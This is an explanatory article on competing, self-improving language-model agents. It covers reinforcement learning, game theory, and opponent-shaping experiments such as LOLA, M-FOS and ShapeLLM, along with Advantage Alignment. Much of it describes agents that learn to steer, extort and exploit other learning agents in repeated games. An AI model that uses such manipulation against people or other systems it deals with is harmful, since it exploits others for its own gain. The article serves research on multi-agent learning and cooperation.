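# Competition Between Self-Improving Language Models Trained Under Different Conditions

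## What it means for language models to compete, improve and differ in training

Self-improving language models compete when two or more AI systems built on them pursue goals that at least partly conflict, while continuing to improve from their own experience. They may sell goods in the same market, play the same game or share a computer system. Two older fields help explain this competition. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, explains how a single model gets better at a task. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains what can happen when several parties pursue their own goals. Differences in training complicate both accounts, because behaviour that works well against one kind of rival can work badly against another.

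### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and computing the probabilities again. The network's weights, which can number in the billions, determine the probabilities. The symbol θ stands for all the weights together.

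A developer turns a language model into an agent by wrapping it in software that feeds it observations and carries out the actions it writes. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) divides an agent's output into ordinary text and actions, such as a search query or a move in a game, which the software recognises and executes. The software returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats, many times on a long task. The agent usually sees only part of the situation. For example, a seller can see a competitor's posted price but not the competitor's costs. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2025) argues that nobody can infer an agent's behaviour from the model alone, because memory, tools and setting also shape it.

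An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to write or do. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define a policy by the model and its context, which is the prompt and any memory the agent carries. So two agents with identical weights can have different policies, and an agent can change its policy mid-match without training. A policy can be very simple. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had a small open model, Gemma 2, play simple repeated games in which each move is a single token, "C" or "D". Apart from an occasional invalid token, the model's policy is just the probability of playing "C" in each situation it can see.

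### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

In reinforcement learning the agent attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The aim fits on one line:

maximise J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here τ is the full record of one attempt, R(τ) is its score, and E is the average over the attempts that the present policy produces. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the main training methods from this one objective. Training moves the weights θ in the direction given by the average of R(τ) multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's own outputs. This raises the probability of everything the agent did in an attempt, in proportion to how well the attempt scored. The environment's responses also shape τ, but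 their probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the calculation. That step becomes important once the environment contains another learner.

On its own, this rule is noisy and can overshoot. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects a batch of attempts and compares each score with a prediction from a second network, the critic. PPO then takes several update steps on the same batch, but stops rewarding a change once an output's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, for example 20 per cent. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, largely because one task went very badly.

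Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, drops the critic that PPO uses. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, the model writes 64 answers to the same question. The procedure scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers score 1 and two score 0, the good ones get +1 and the bad ones −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this saves memory, since PPO's critic is usually another copy of the language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents, where the group is made up of whole task attempts instead of single answers.

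The group contains only the model's own attempts. If a rival is so strong that every attempt loses, or so weak that every attempt wins, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

Training can also improve a model only by making it more dependable at things it could already do. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but it did not make the model more likely to produce at least one right answer in many tries. This kind of improvement may be enough to win a contest, but it is different from finding a move nobody had tried.

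### Three places where improvement can occur

Self-improvement means that a system uses its own experience to raise its performance, by changing its weights or other parts of itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent as a combination of assets, architecture and model parameters, any of which the agent can update. For competing models, the simplest division is into notes and prompts, code, and weights.

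Notes are the easiest to change. An agent that has lost a negotiation might record that a certain buyer always accepts the second offer, then read that note before the next meeting. This changes its policy but not its weights. In code, the agent might rewrite the software that controls when to call the model, which tools to offer it and how to check its work. It might also write a program that competes in its place, as in experiments where programs evolve to beat one another. Weights change through training with methods such as PPO or GRPO. Zhou and colleagues observe that the deeper a change goes, the more decisions it can affect and the harder it becomes to trace or undo. A developer can simply delete a bad line from a notes file, but undoing a bad weight update generally requires going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training.

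Researchers disagree about how much a system must do by itself to count as self-improving. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require autonomy, meaning no continuing human annotation or correction, and continuity, meaning repeated rounds that each build on the last. They allow outside graders and teacher models as long as the loop runs automatically. Gao and colleagues require a lasting change in the policy that comes from the agent's own experience, but include early systems that still rely on people. Zhou and colleagues also require better results, so a stored lesson counts only if the agent reuses it and does better than it did before the update.

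They also separate improving the agent from improving the program it writes, and so leave out AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms. This distinction is sensible when the question is whether the agent has learned anything. In a competition, though, the program may be what competes against the rival. A better program then counts as an improvement in code, but separate evidence is needed to show that the model behind it has improved.

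### Five ways training can differ

A training condition is any aspect of training that can differ between competing models. *DeepSeekMath* breaks the update of any training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm. The base model and the update schedule can also differ, giving five conditions in total.

The same work contains small experiments on most of these, all with single models doing mathematics:

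- Base model: two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model received identical mathematical training. The one that had first trained on code solved 21.9 per cent of a set of school word problems, against 19.1 per cent for the one that had first trained on general text.
- Data: a model that learned from correct answers sampled from its current self did about as well early on as one that learned from answers sampled from its starting version, and pulled clearly ahead later.
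- Reward: scoring each step of the reasoning worked better than scoring only the end of the answer.
- Learning rule: GRPO beat a method that reinforces all correct answers equally and never penalises wrong ones. That comparison also replaced a simple correctness check with a learned scoring model, so it does not isolate the learning rule.

The clearest example of different update schedules comes from games. Garcia Segura and colleagues pair a player whose weights change after every episode of 20 rounds with one whose weights change only after five episodes, so the slower player faces several versions of its rival before its own weights change.

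Once the models compete, each of these differences affects the others. Two models might start with the same data but different rewards. The rewards lead them to act differently, and because each learns from the matches it has played, their data soon differ too. Each model also produces part of the other's training data. An experimenter can equalise the data before a contest but is unlikely to keep them equal during it.

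Language models can compete in two standard arrangements, self-play and cross-play. Self-play trains or tests a model against copies of itself, sometimes earlier checkpoints, and it helped Go programs surpass the best human players. Cross-play tests separately trained models against each other. Because two current copies of a model have had the same training, self-play between them cannot show what happens when the model competes against one trained differently.

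### Two learners instead of one

With a single model the problem was to maximise J(θ). With two, the score of each depends on both sets of weights. Player i tries to

maximise J_i(θ_i, θ_j)

by moving θ_i, while player j moves θ_j to maximise a score of its own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) set the problem up this way in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and describe the naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. At each step it computes how J_i would change with θ_i if θ_j stayed where it is, and moves accordingly.

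The environment dropped out of the single-model calculation because its behaviour did not depend on θ. In competition, the rival is part of the environment. Its weights are constant within one batch of play, so it drops out in the same way, and the naive learner's gradient is correct for the rival that produced the batch. Once the rival updates, J_i becomes a different function of θ_i, and the direction that previously increased it may no longer do so. This is non-stationarity, meaning that a learner's environment changes because other learners in it are changing. The safeguards in PPO do not address it because they limit how far the learner's own policy moves from the one that collected the data, not how far the rival has moved in the meantime.

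For small steps the effect splits into two parts:

change in J_i ≈ (effect of θ_i's own move) + (effect of θ_j's move)

Gradient ascent makes the first part positive or zero. The second part can be positive or negative. If one model's gain is exactly the other's loss, the second part is negative or zero when the rival follows its own gradient. Both models can then improve at every step while the score between them barely changes, so a flat score is poor evidence that neither model is learning.

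The naive learner also doesn't account for how its own play affects the next change in θ_j. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another learner will update. None of this requires both players to update their weights. If a rival only rewrites its notes, its policy still changes, and so does the other player's J_i.

### Zero-sum games, mixed motives and the prisoner's dilemma

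How much harm a changing rival does depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, the players' scores always add up to zero. Matching pennies is a standard example. Both players choose heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. If the matching player picks heads with probability p and the other with probability q, the matching player's average score is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The matching player should therefore play more heads when q is above one half and fewer when it is below, so its best direction of change reverses whenever the rival's q crosses one half.

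The pair p = q = ½ is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. The two naive learners that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on this game hovered around this equilibrium, with average scores of −0.03 and 0.03.

Markets and negotiations are mostly mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues use the payoffs below, with player 1's points first:

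| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 4 points by defecting instead of 3. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 1 point by defecting instead of 0. Defecting earns one more point either way, and the same holds for player 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Neither player can gain by switching alone, but each earns only 1 point, when mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

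These payoffs also show non-stationarity in plain numbers. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, whatever happened before. Player 1's average score works out to

J_1 = 1 − p + 3q

If both players start with p at 0.5, each earns 2 points a round. Player 1 calculates that cutting its p to 0.4 would raise its score to 2.1, which is correct if player 2 stays at 0.5. But player 2 reasons the same way and also cuts its p to 0.4, so both score 1.8. Each change would have helped against the rival's old strategy, but together they leave both players worse off. If both keep cutting p in this way, they end up with 1 point each.

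Repetition opens a way out. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the players meet again and can react to what happened last time. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over 20 rounds two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each, while a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 4 once and 1 nineteen times, or 23. Cooperation now pays for a selfish player, provided the rival reciprocates. (If both sides can count the rounds and know which is the last, the logic frays, since nobody can punish a defection in the final round, and then the round before it has the same problem.)

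Naive learners tend not to find this way out. Foerster and colleagues saw pairs of simple naive learners settle into mutual defection, and Garcia Segura and colleagues saw the same with language models. A possible reason, based on the formula for J_1, is that cooperating a bit less always looks like a gain until the rival reciprocates, and a rival under the same pressure has little chance to learn to reciprocate.

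Nobody can write out a payoff table for two agents running rival shops, let alone compute the equilibrium, but the game-theoretic terms still help to specify what an experiment has measured. The three main questions are how the rivals' training differs, what they update while they compete (weights, notes, code or nothing), and what they are competing for. The two naive language models in the prisoner's dilemma are trained the same way, update their weights after every 20 rounds, and compete for points in a mixed-motive game. When their training differs only in that one player has a running tally of past play and a slower update schedule, that player ends up with almost 4 points a round and its rival gets almost none.

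## A learner trained to influence how its opponent learns

That lopsided result comes from an opponent-shaping experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues. Apart from the tally and the slower schedule, the two players differed in some settings of the learning algorithm. Researchers had already developed opponent shaping in much smaller neural networks, and that work explains how one learner can steer another.

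### Adding the opponent's next update to the gradient

Foerster and colleagues tested 50 pairs of naive learners in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. The learners did badly, averaging −1.98 points a round.

Their alternative, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has player 1 maximise the score it would get after the opponent's next update:

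J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂J₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step a naive opponent would take and η is the size of that step. For small steps, and after one simplification, player 1 should move its weights in the direction

∂J₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂J₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²J₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) calls the two parts the direct term and the shaping term. The direct term is the naive learner's gradient. The shaping term is what player 1 would gain from a change in the opponent's weights, multiplied by player 1's influence over that change. The same structure holds if the opponent updates a belief about player 1 instead of its weights.

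A small calculation shows what the shaping term does. With the payoffs from the previous section, a player that cooperates at rate p against an opponent that cooperates at rate q earns 1 − p + 3q. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q whatever has happened. Player 1 cooperates with probability a if the opponent cooperated last time, and with probability b if it defected. Player 1's cooperation rate is then b + (a − b)q, and the opponent earns

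J₂ = 1 − q + 3[b + (a − b)q]

The slope of J₂ with respect to q is 3(a − b) − 1. If player 1 ignores the opponent's moves, a equals b and the slope is −1, so a naive opponent learns to defect. Player 1 can make the same opponent learn to cooperate by reacting to its moves so that a exceeds b by more than one third, which makes the slope positive.

When a, b and q are 0.5 and η is 0.1, the direct term for a is −0.5, because cooperating lowers player 1's immediate score, but the shaping term is +0.9, so LOLA raises a. For b, the direct term is −0.5 and the shaping term is −0.9, so LOLA lowers b. Both changes move player 1 towards tit-for-tat.

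Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA players learned to play tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA pairs averaged a score of −1.06. When a LOLA player met a naive learner, the LOLA player scored −1.28 and the naive learner scored −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners would have.

However, LOLA requires the opponent's weights, rewards and learning rule, and it looks only one update ahead. Its second derivatives are also noisy when estimated from sampled play. In a grid game where cooperation means collecting coins of one's own colour, LOLA players chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to each other's weights, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer the weights from behaviour.

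LOLA also makes a false assumption whenever its opponent is another LOLA player. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each player expects to steer the other without having to adapt itself. This can lead to heavy losses in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. In a version where each driver loses 100 points in a crash, two LOLA players averaged −85.96.

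### Shaping by trial and error

That chicken result comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which proposed M-FOS, a method that needs no derivatives of the opponent's learning. M-FOS treats each episode of the game as one move in a larger game. A "meta-policy" chooses how its player will behave in the next episode, then chooses again after the opponent updates. After 100 episodes, a standard method such as PPO adjusts the meta-policy to raise its total score. A choice that loses points now can therefore raise the total if it leaves the opponent easier to exploit later.

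In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which is better than the score for mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −2.14, worse than the score for mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent was cooperating, then switched back and forth between defection and something close to extortion. Extortion gives the opponent a reason to cooperate but keeps most of the benefit for the extorter.

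A fixed extortion strategy cannot push the opponent's average below −2, because the opponent can always defect. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the naive learner's slow updates, which do not reach the best reply in one step. But speed was not a complete defence. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 against an opponent that could see its next policy and calculate the best reply. (M-FOS also had an advantage of its own in these small games, since it could read both players' current policies.)

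*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SHAPER, which combines the two levels of M-FOS in one recurrent network. This network carries a hidden state, a numerical summary of what it has seen, from one step to the next. SHAPER needs memory of the current episode, called history, to use strategies such as tit-for-tat, and memory of earlier episodes, called context, to track how the opponent has been changing. It keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next and clears it only at the end of a trial, a series of episodes against the same opponent.

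Shaping does not always hurt the opponent. In a grid-world prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER averaged 22.44 points an episode and its naive opponent averaged 21.49. When naive learners took SHAPER's place, neither side averaged more than 7.

These methods are hard to apply to language models. LOLA would need second derivatives across an enormous number of weights, and M-FOS would need a second agent to direct the first. SHAPER depends on a recurrent hidden state, which the transformers behind most language models do not have. A transformer can use earlier episodes only if its input text includes information about them.

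### How ShapeLLM works

Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore put the memory in the prompt. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one player as a shaper and leaves the other as a naive learner. Both are the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, gemma-2-2b-it, and PPO trains a small set of added weights in each. Training has three nested levels:

1. In each round, both players read a prompt and write their one-token moves. A player that writes anything but the two allowed tokens pays a penalty, and the round does not enter the record of play.
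2. An episode is 20 rounds, and five games run in parallel. The naive learner sees the payoffs and the previous round's moves. It updates its weights after every episode, using the 100 rounds it has just played.
3. A trial is five episodes. The shaper also sees a tally of all earlier rounds in the trial, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". It updates its weights only when the trial ends, to raise its total score over the whole trial.

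The history is the previous round's moves, and the context is the tally. The tally stays short however long the trial lasts, but it doesn't record the order of events. Its counts add up to the number of rounds played, so the shaper could in principle work out how much of the trial is left. The shaper never sees the opponent's weights, so it can detect an update only through its effect on play.

### One trial by hand

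The simplified opponent from the LOLA calculation shows why a shaper can benefit from passing up the best reply. The opponent starts with q = 0.5 and, after each episode, changes q by one tenth of the slope of its own score. If the shaper plays tit-for-tat (a = 1, b = 0), the slope is +2 and q rises by 0.2. If the shaper always defects, the slope is −1 and q falls by 0.1. Ignoring the opening round, when tit-for-tat has nothing to copy, the shaper scores 1 + 2q a round with tit-for-tat and 1 + 3q with defection.

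Defection is therefore the best reply to the opponent's current policy in every episode. The table compares a player that always defects with one that plays tit-for-tat for two episodes and then defects.

| Episode | q if player always defects | Score per round | q if player shapes first | Shaper's strategy | Score per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | tit-for-tat | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | tit-for-tat | 2.4 |
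| 3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | defect | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | defect | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | defect | 3.1 |
| Average | | 1.9 | | | 2.92 |

Over 100 rounds, shaping earns 292 points and constant defection earns 190. Tit-for-tat throughout would earn 264. The shaper gives up 10 points in the first episode and more than recovers them by the end of the third. A naive learner in the shaper's position would not accept this early loss, because it updates after each episode and calculates its gradient as if q will stay the same.

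Learning faster would not protect the opponent from the shaper. Even if the opponent switched to its best reply after every episode, the shaper could earn 2.4 points a round by alternating between tit-for-tat and defection, compared with 1.3 for constant defection, because the opponent would always be responding to the previous episode's strategy.

### What the shapers earned

After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average points per round. The shaping results come from five training runs with different random seeds, and some baseline results come from ten.

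| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma imply that the shaper defected while its opponent cooperated in at least 96 per cent of rounds. Both players cooperated often at the start of training. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and slowly reduced it further.

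In matching pennies, the shaper matched its opponent's choice more than 99 per cent of the time, although heads and tails came up about equally often, so the opponent's moves must have become almost completely predictable. In chicken, when one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first earns 3 points and the second earns 1. When two naive learners played each other, it was random which one ended up going straight, whereas the shaper secured the 3 points by going straight early in training.

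Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where each earns 4 points if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Nine in ten naive pairs settled for hare, for 1 point each. With a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, while its opponent's rewards stayed the same. Every run ended in mutual cooperation, even though the opponent could still earn more in any single round by defecting. The shaper's reward alone therefore doesn't explain why the opponent cooperated.

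### Other explanations for the result

The shaper sees more than its opponent, which might alone explain its success. To check, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a tally that restarted with each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still got 1 point. In chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 against 1.38, but it got the worse outcome in every run when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, which also changed that player's starting behaviour.

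This test still leaves other differences between the shaper and its opponent, since the shaper updated less often and used different PPO settings. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, its learning rate was one tenth of the opponent's. The researchers adjusted the shaper's settings for different games and opponents, partly because the default settings gave very different results from one seed to another. The version that Garcia Segura and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 adds a more direct test. Removing only the record of earlier episodes made shaping fail in the prisoner's dilemma, so the slower schedule does not produce the effect without memory across episodes.

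The opponent accepted 0.10 points when it could have earned at least 1 by defecting, probably partly because it explored too little. A model that almost always writes "C" rarely finds out what "D" would earn. Something similar happened when the researchers reversed the order of the actions in the prompt. Both players began by cooperating about 99 per cent of the time, and in some runs their behaviour did not change until the researchers added a reward for trying both actions. The shaper did make a difference, since the naive pairs in the main experiment learned to defect, but an opponent that explored more might have avoided being exploited.

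The shaper also did well in most other checks. It earned between 3.95 and 3.99 points in the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Presenting the payoffs as a table reduced its score to 3.50 and raised the opponent's to 0.53. Games of 50 or 100 rounds gave nearly the same scores as games of 20. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent and each prompt, so these checks show that the training method is robust, but not that a trained shaper could exploit an opponent it had never met.

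The models were also very small. The ICLR version reports successful shaping with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so the effect is less likely to be specific to Gemma, but that model is even smaller. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or easier to shape. They also point out that models limited to one-token moves cannot promise, threaten or negotiate, any of which could change the outcome.

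### Opponents that are not naive

Every opponent in the ShapeLLM experiments was a naive learner, and two shapers may behave quite differently together. Two M-FOS players averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is almost full cooperation. They first trained against naive learners, which were gradually replaced with other M-FOS players. Later methods, including Advantage Alignment, shape an opponent using estimates of how much it values different outcomes.

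*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that an opponent can shape an agent's behavior even when the agent's weights are fixed. The researchers trained small sequence models, which choose each move from the record of play so far, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. After training against many fixed strategies, a model could work out what kind of opponent it faced and adapt within a single game. The researchers then froze this model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt. A language model that adapts to its prompt might have the same weakness, although the experiments did not test one.

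When two of the extorting models trained against each other, both became more cooperative, since each was pushing the other towards cooperation. Selfish models also learned to cooperate without a separate extortion stage when they played half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which they faced. If the researchers identified the opponent at the start, or removed the fixed strategies from training, the models fell back into mutual defection, even though the game and its rewards stayed the same.

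Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested shaping against a tougher set of rivals. Their method, DUOS, trains one network to learn a rule for updating another network's policy, using only that player's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. Training includes six rounds in which the researchers build a new opponent to exploit the current rule, then train the rule further against a mixture of opponents that includes these exploiters. Each exploiter can see the DUOS player's current policy before choosing its own. DUOS had the highest average score in tournaments across five games, against rivals that included established shaping methods, some of which could read their opponents' policies or weights. The result shows that shaping can work without access to a rival's internals, but the players were small networks making simple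 moves, so it doesn't show how well shaping would work between large language models.

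## Selfish and shared rewards in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained learned to exploit its opponent. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead wanted a language model that cooperates with willing partners but does not give way to greedy ones. They trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct under three objectives and then made the copies play each other. The weights stayed fixed during these matches, so the scores measure the finished policies and do not show what would happen if the rivals kept learning from each other.

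### Three objectives for one base model

Each agent trains a small set of added weights through self-play. The model uses the same weights to play both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is.

The baseline is a multi-agent version of GRPO in which each player learns from its own points. Ordinary GRPO compares many answers to the same prompt, but doing this at every round of a repeated game would require exponentially many games. Piche and colleagues instead play a group of games with the same random draws. They compare what a player earns from a given round onwards with the average for that round in the group's other games. The difference is the player's advantage, A.

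The summed-reward condition uses the same procedure, but each player's reward is the total of both players' points.

Advantage Alignment keeps each player's own reward and changes the learning rule. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed it for small networks. In round t, training reinforces player 1's output in proportion to

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)]

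The first term is the ordinary GRPO signal, which rewards player 1 for earning more than usual. The second term multiplies the opponent's current advantage by a running total of player 1's past advantages. It rewards helping the opponent when this total is positive, meaning earlier rounds went well for player 1, and hurting the opponent when the total is negative. β sets the strength of the second term, and γ, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight.

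Suppose player 1's advantage in the previous round was +2, and that cooperating now gives player 1 an advantage of −1 and the opponent one of +3. With the settings for the prisoner's dilemma (β = 0.5, γ = 0.9), the second term is 0.45 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43. The total is −1 + 2.43 = +1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the previous advantage had been −2, the total would be −3.43 and training would make cooperation less likely, so the resulting behaviour is close to tit-for-tat.

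Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the opponent is learning to maximise its own return and that it chooses an action more often the more valuable that action is to it. Player 1 can therefore make one of the opponent's actions more common by raising its value to the opponent. If the opponent did something helpful in round 3, player 1 can raise the value of that action by treating the opponent well from round 4 onwards. This is why the formula pairs player 1's past advantages with the opponent's present one. Unlike LOLA, the method needs no second derivatives.

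The multiplication has a flaw, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues found that when β was too large, agents could increase the second term by doing badly themselves, so they used the smallest β that reliably led agents away from greedy play. Duque and colleagues prove that the second term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so agents that fall into it can stay there.

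### The three games

All three games last ten rounds. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments, except that a lone defector earns 5 points instead of 4. The prompt labels the moves A and B and omits the game's name, because the game probably appears in the model's training data.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both can see all the values. They always value some items differently, but the full set is worth the same to both. Each player requests a number of each item. If the requests for an item total more than ten, the players get shares in proportion to their requests, so if both ask for all ten, each gets five. If both players always ask for everything, each would average 82.5 points a round. If they give each item to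 whoever values it more and evenly split the items they value equally, each would average 127.5.

Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, ten coins, but adds private information and conversation. Each player gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither can see the other's hand, so each writes one message before both make their requests. Both see the hands and requests before the next round, which exposes any lies.

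The best joint strategy in Trust-and-Split is to tell the truth and give all the coins to the player with the winning hand. That player gets 100 points and the other gets 0, so each averages 50 as the hands even out. If both players always ask for every coin, they average 27.5. A player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for every coin, but makes the other player lose 50.

### Who exploits whom

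Agents trained on their own points became greedy in all three games, as did agents built on models from the Llama and Gemma families. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

For the cross-play tests, Piche and colleagues trained agents from eight random seeds and played 256 games per seed. The table shows the points per round that each row's agent earned against each column's agent in Trust-and-Split, with the standard deviation across seeds.

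| | Against own reward | Against summed reward | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 ± 0.0 | 50.6 ± 0.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| Summed reward | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 37.1 ± 9.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 44.9 ± 6.3 | 41.6 ± 8.5 |

The own-reward agents scored 27.5 against themselves, exactly what they would score if both sides always asked for everything. Against summed-reward agents they earned 50.6, while the summed-reward agents earned 17.5. They earned only 30.0 against agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

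The summed-reward agents earned almost the maximum with each other but did very badly against greedy agents. A simple generous player, who asks for all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand, would earn 25 against an opponent that is always greedy. The summed-reward agents earned less than that. One likely reason is that they had trained only with partners who shared their goal, so they had no practice resisting a greedy one. Duque and colleagues saw the same weakness in small networks. PPO agents with shared rewards did well together, but kept cooperating while ordinary PPO agents exploited them.

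The Advantage Alignment agents resisted exploitation by the greedy agents, scoring only 1.3 points less against them than two greedy agents would score against each other. They averaged 41.6 among themselves, but that average includes two of the eight seeds that ended up always defecting. If those two scored 27.5 against themselves, the other six must have averaged about 46.

The two failed seeds may also explain why Advantage Alignment seems to exploit summed-reward partners, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1. If the failed seeds did as well against these partners as the own-reward agents did, the other six seeds earned about 43 points and their partners about 44.

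Split No-Comm gives clearer evidence of exploitation. In this game, Piche and colleagues could use hand-written opponents. The cooperator asks for all of the items it values more than the other player does, none of the items the other player values more, and half of the items they value equally. The defector asks for everything. The score for two cooperators comes from the rules of the game, and the other scores come from play.

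| | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 127.5 | 68.3 ± 0.0 | 102.7 ± 19.4 |
| Defector | 141.7 ± 0.0 | 82.5 ± 0.0 | 86.5 ± 1.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | 134.0 ± 5.3 | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 109.8 ± 17.5 |

Two seeds also failed in this game, but after the same correction the other six still score about 131 points to the cooperator's 114. So the successful agents take some advantage of a partner that never retaliates. They lose almost nothing to a defector, which scores 86.5 against them, compared with 141.7 against the cooperator.

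In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with constant cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost the opening round and then defected. An exact tit-for-tat player facing a constant defector would average 0.9 points a round, while the defector would average 1.4.

Prompting a model to play tit-for-tat would take much less compute than training it. An untrained model with such a prompt roughly followed the instruction in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

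Besides having a different objective, Advantage Alignment agents play half their training games against saved earlier versions of themselves, which the other two kinds do not. To check whether this explains the result, Piche and colleagues set β to zero and kept the saved opponents. The agents became greedy in all three seeds of each game, so practice against old versions is not enough on its own. The practice does matter, though, because removing it from the full method lowered the score in Split No-Comm from 111.4 to 82.7, the level of constant greed.

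### How the result depends on the partners

An agent's overall rank depends on which other agents are in the tournament. Averaging each row of the Trust-and-Split table gives Advantage Alignment 37.6 points, own reward 36.0 and summed reward 34.8. Its lead over own reward is much smaller than the variation between Advantage Alignment seeds. Removing the own-reward agents puts summed reward slightly ahead of Advantage Alignment, 43.5 to 43.3. If only the Advantage Alignment agents are removed, own reward wins easily.

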